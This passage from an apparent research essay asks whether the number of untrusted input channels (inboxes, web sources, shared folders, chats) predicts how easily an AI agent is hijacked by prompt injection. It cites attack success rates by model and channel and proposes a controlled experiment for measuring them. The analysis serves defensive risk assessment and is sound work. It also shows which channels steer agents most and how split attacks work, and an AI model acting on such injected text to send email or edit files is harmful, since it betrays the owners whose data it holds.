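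Even a complete list of incidents would leave out the agents that had none. If 90% of compromised agents read email and 90% of all agents do too, the list would be little evidence that reading email makes compromise more likely.

### The case for counting and the case against

The best argument for counting is that it doesn't depend on which attacks a tester knows. In the *SEAL* experiment, the agent with 20 tools withstood the old attack but failed against the new one, though its number of tools hadn't changed. An owner who had treated every extra tool as extra exposure would have judged the risk more accurately than one who relied on the old attack's result. Owners can also count channels before deployment, when they can still easily leave one out.

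However, a channel count doesn't account for the model, which can matter more than anything else. Shavit tested GPT-5.2 in a pilot of 20 runs on AgentDojo, using the same kind of attack that had worked 45.7% of the time on GPT-4o. The attacker's text reached the agent in every run, but the agent never followed it. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 14%, but that is still far below 45.7%, and the channels were the same.

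A count also gives the same weight to text in very different roles. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tested a coding agent running GPT-5.4 and found that channels meant to carry instructions generally steered the agent more than its working environment did. Attacks in a prompt succeeded up to 100% of the time, compared with at most 30% for attacks in a data file. A count leaves out privilege too, even though Alhindi's restrictions on functions cut attack success by about six-sevenths.

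These objections are weaker when an owner compares two versions of the same agent, because the model and its privileges stay the same. The owner still assumes that an extra channel can't help the defender, which is plausible, but no experiment has measured how much it helps the attacker.

### The missing experiment

To measure this, a tester would have to change only the number of untrusted channels. Connecting more channels also adds tools, descriptions and text, so a better design would give the office assistant eight channels in every run, two each of inboxes, web sources, shared folders and group chats. The attacker could write to one, two, four or all eight, and the others would carry similar text from trusted people. The assistant would always hold the same private data and have the same two harmful actions, sending email and editing files.

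The choice of open channels should vary as well as their number. With two open, the tester could compare two inboxes with an inbox and a chat. Let $x_k$ be the number of open channels of kind $k$, and $p_k$ the chance that an attack through one such channel succeeds on its own. If the channels are independent, the chance $P$ that at least one attack succeeds satisfies

$$-\ln(1-P) = \sum_k x_k \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_k = -\ln(1-p_k)$$

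On this scale, independent channels add up, and a plain count is the right measure if every $\lambda_k$ is the same. The rates that Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban found for GPT-5.3-Codex, 20% through the inbox and 34% through a file, give $\lambda_k$ values of 0.22 and 0.42, so a file would count for nearly twice as much as an inbox. But their user requests also differed between channels, which the new experiment would have to avoid. Results below the predicted sum would suggest that the same attacks work through every channel, while results above it would suggest that attackers gain from combining channels.

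Attackers would need to be free to search for such combinations. According to *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the pieces of a divided attack can arrive over successive interactions, so each run should include more than one user request. The attackers should also tune their attacks separately for each arrangement, since *SEAL*'s original attack would have led to the wrong conclusion about larger tool sets.

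The experiment also needs to control the number of attempts. If attackers get 200 attempts per channel, eight channels give them 1,600, and success may rise only because they try more often. Running the experiment once with a fixed total and once with a fixed number per channel would separate the effect of more channels from that of more attempts. Further runs could keep the channels fixed and vary the harmful actions available to the agent, which would show whether an owner gains more from removing a channel or an action.

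All this would take a lot of work. To distinguish reliably between attack success rates of 10% and 15%, a tester would need about 680 independent scenarios for each arrangement, more than the 629 attack cases in all of AgentDojo. For rates of 1% and 2%, which are more realistic for the best current models, they would need about 2,300. They would also have to repeat the tests on several models, since the weakest channel differs between them.

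The test results would still describe attacks that testers chose. Finding out whether agents with more channels are compromised more often in ordinary use would require records from many organisations. The records would need to list each agent's channels, permissions, workload and incidents, and include agents that had no incidents.
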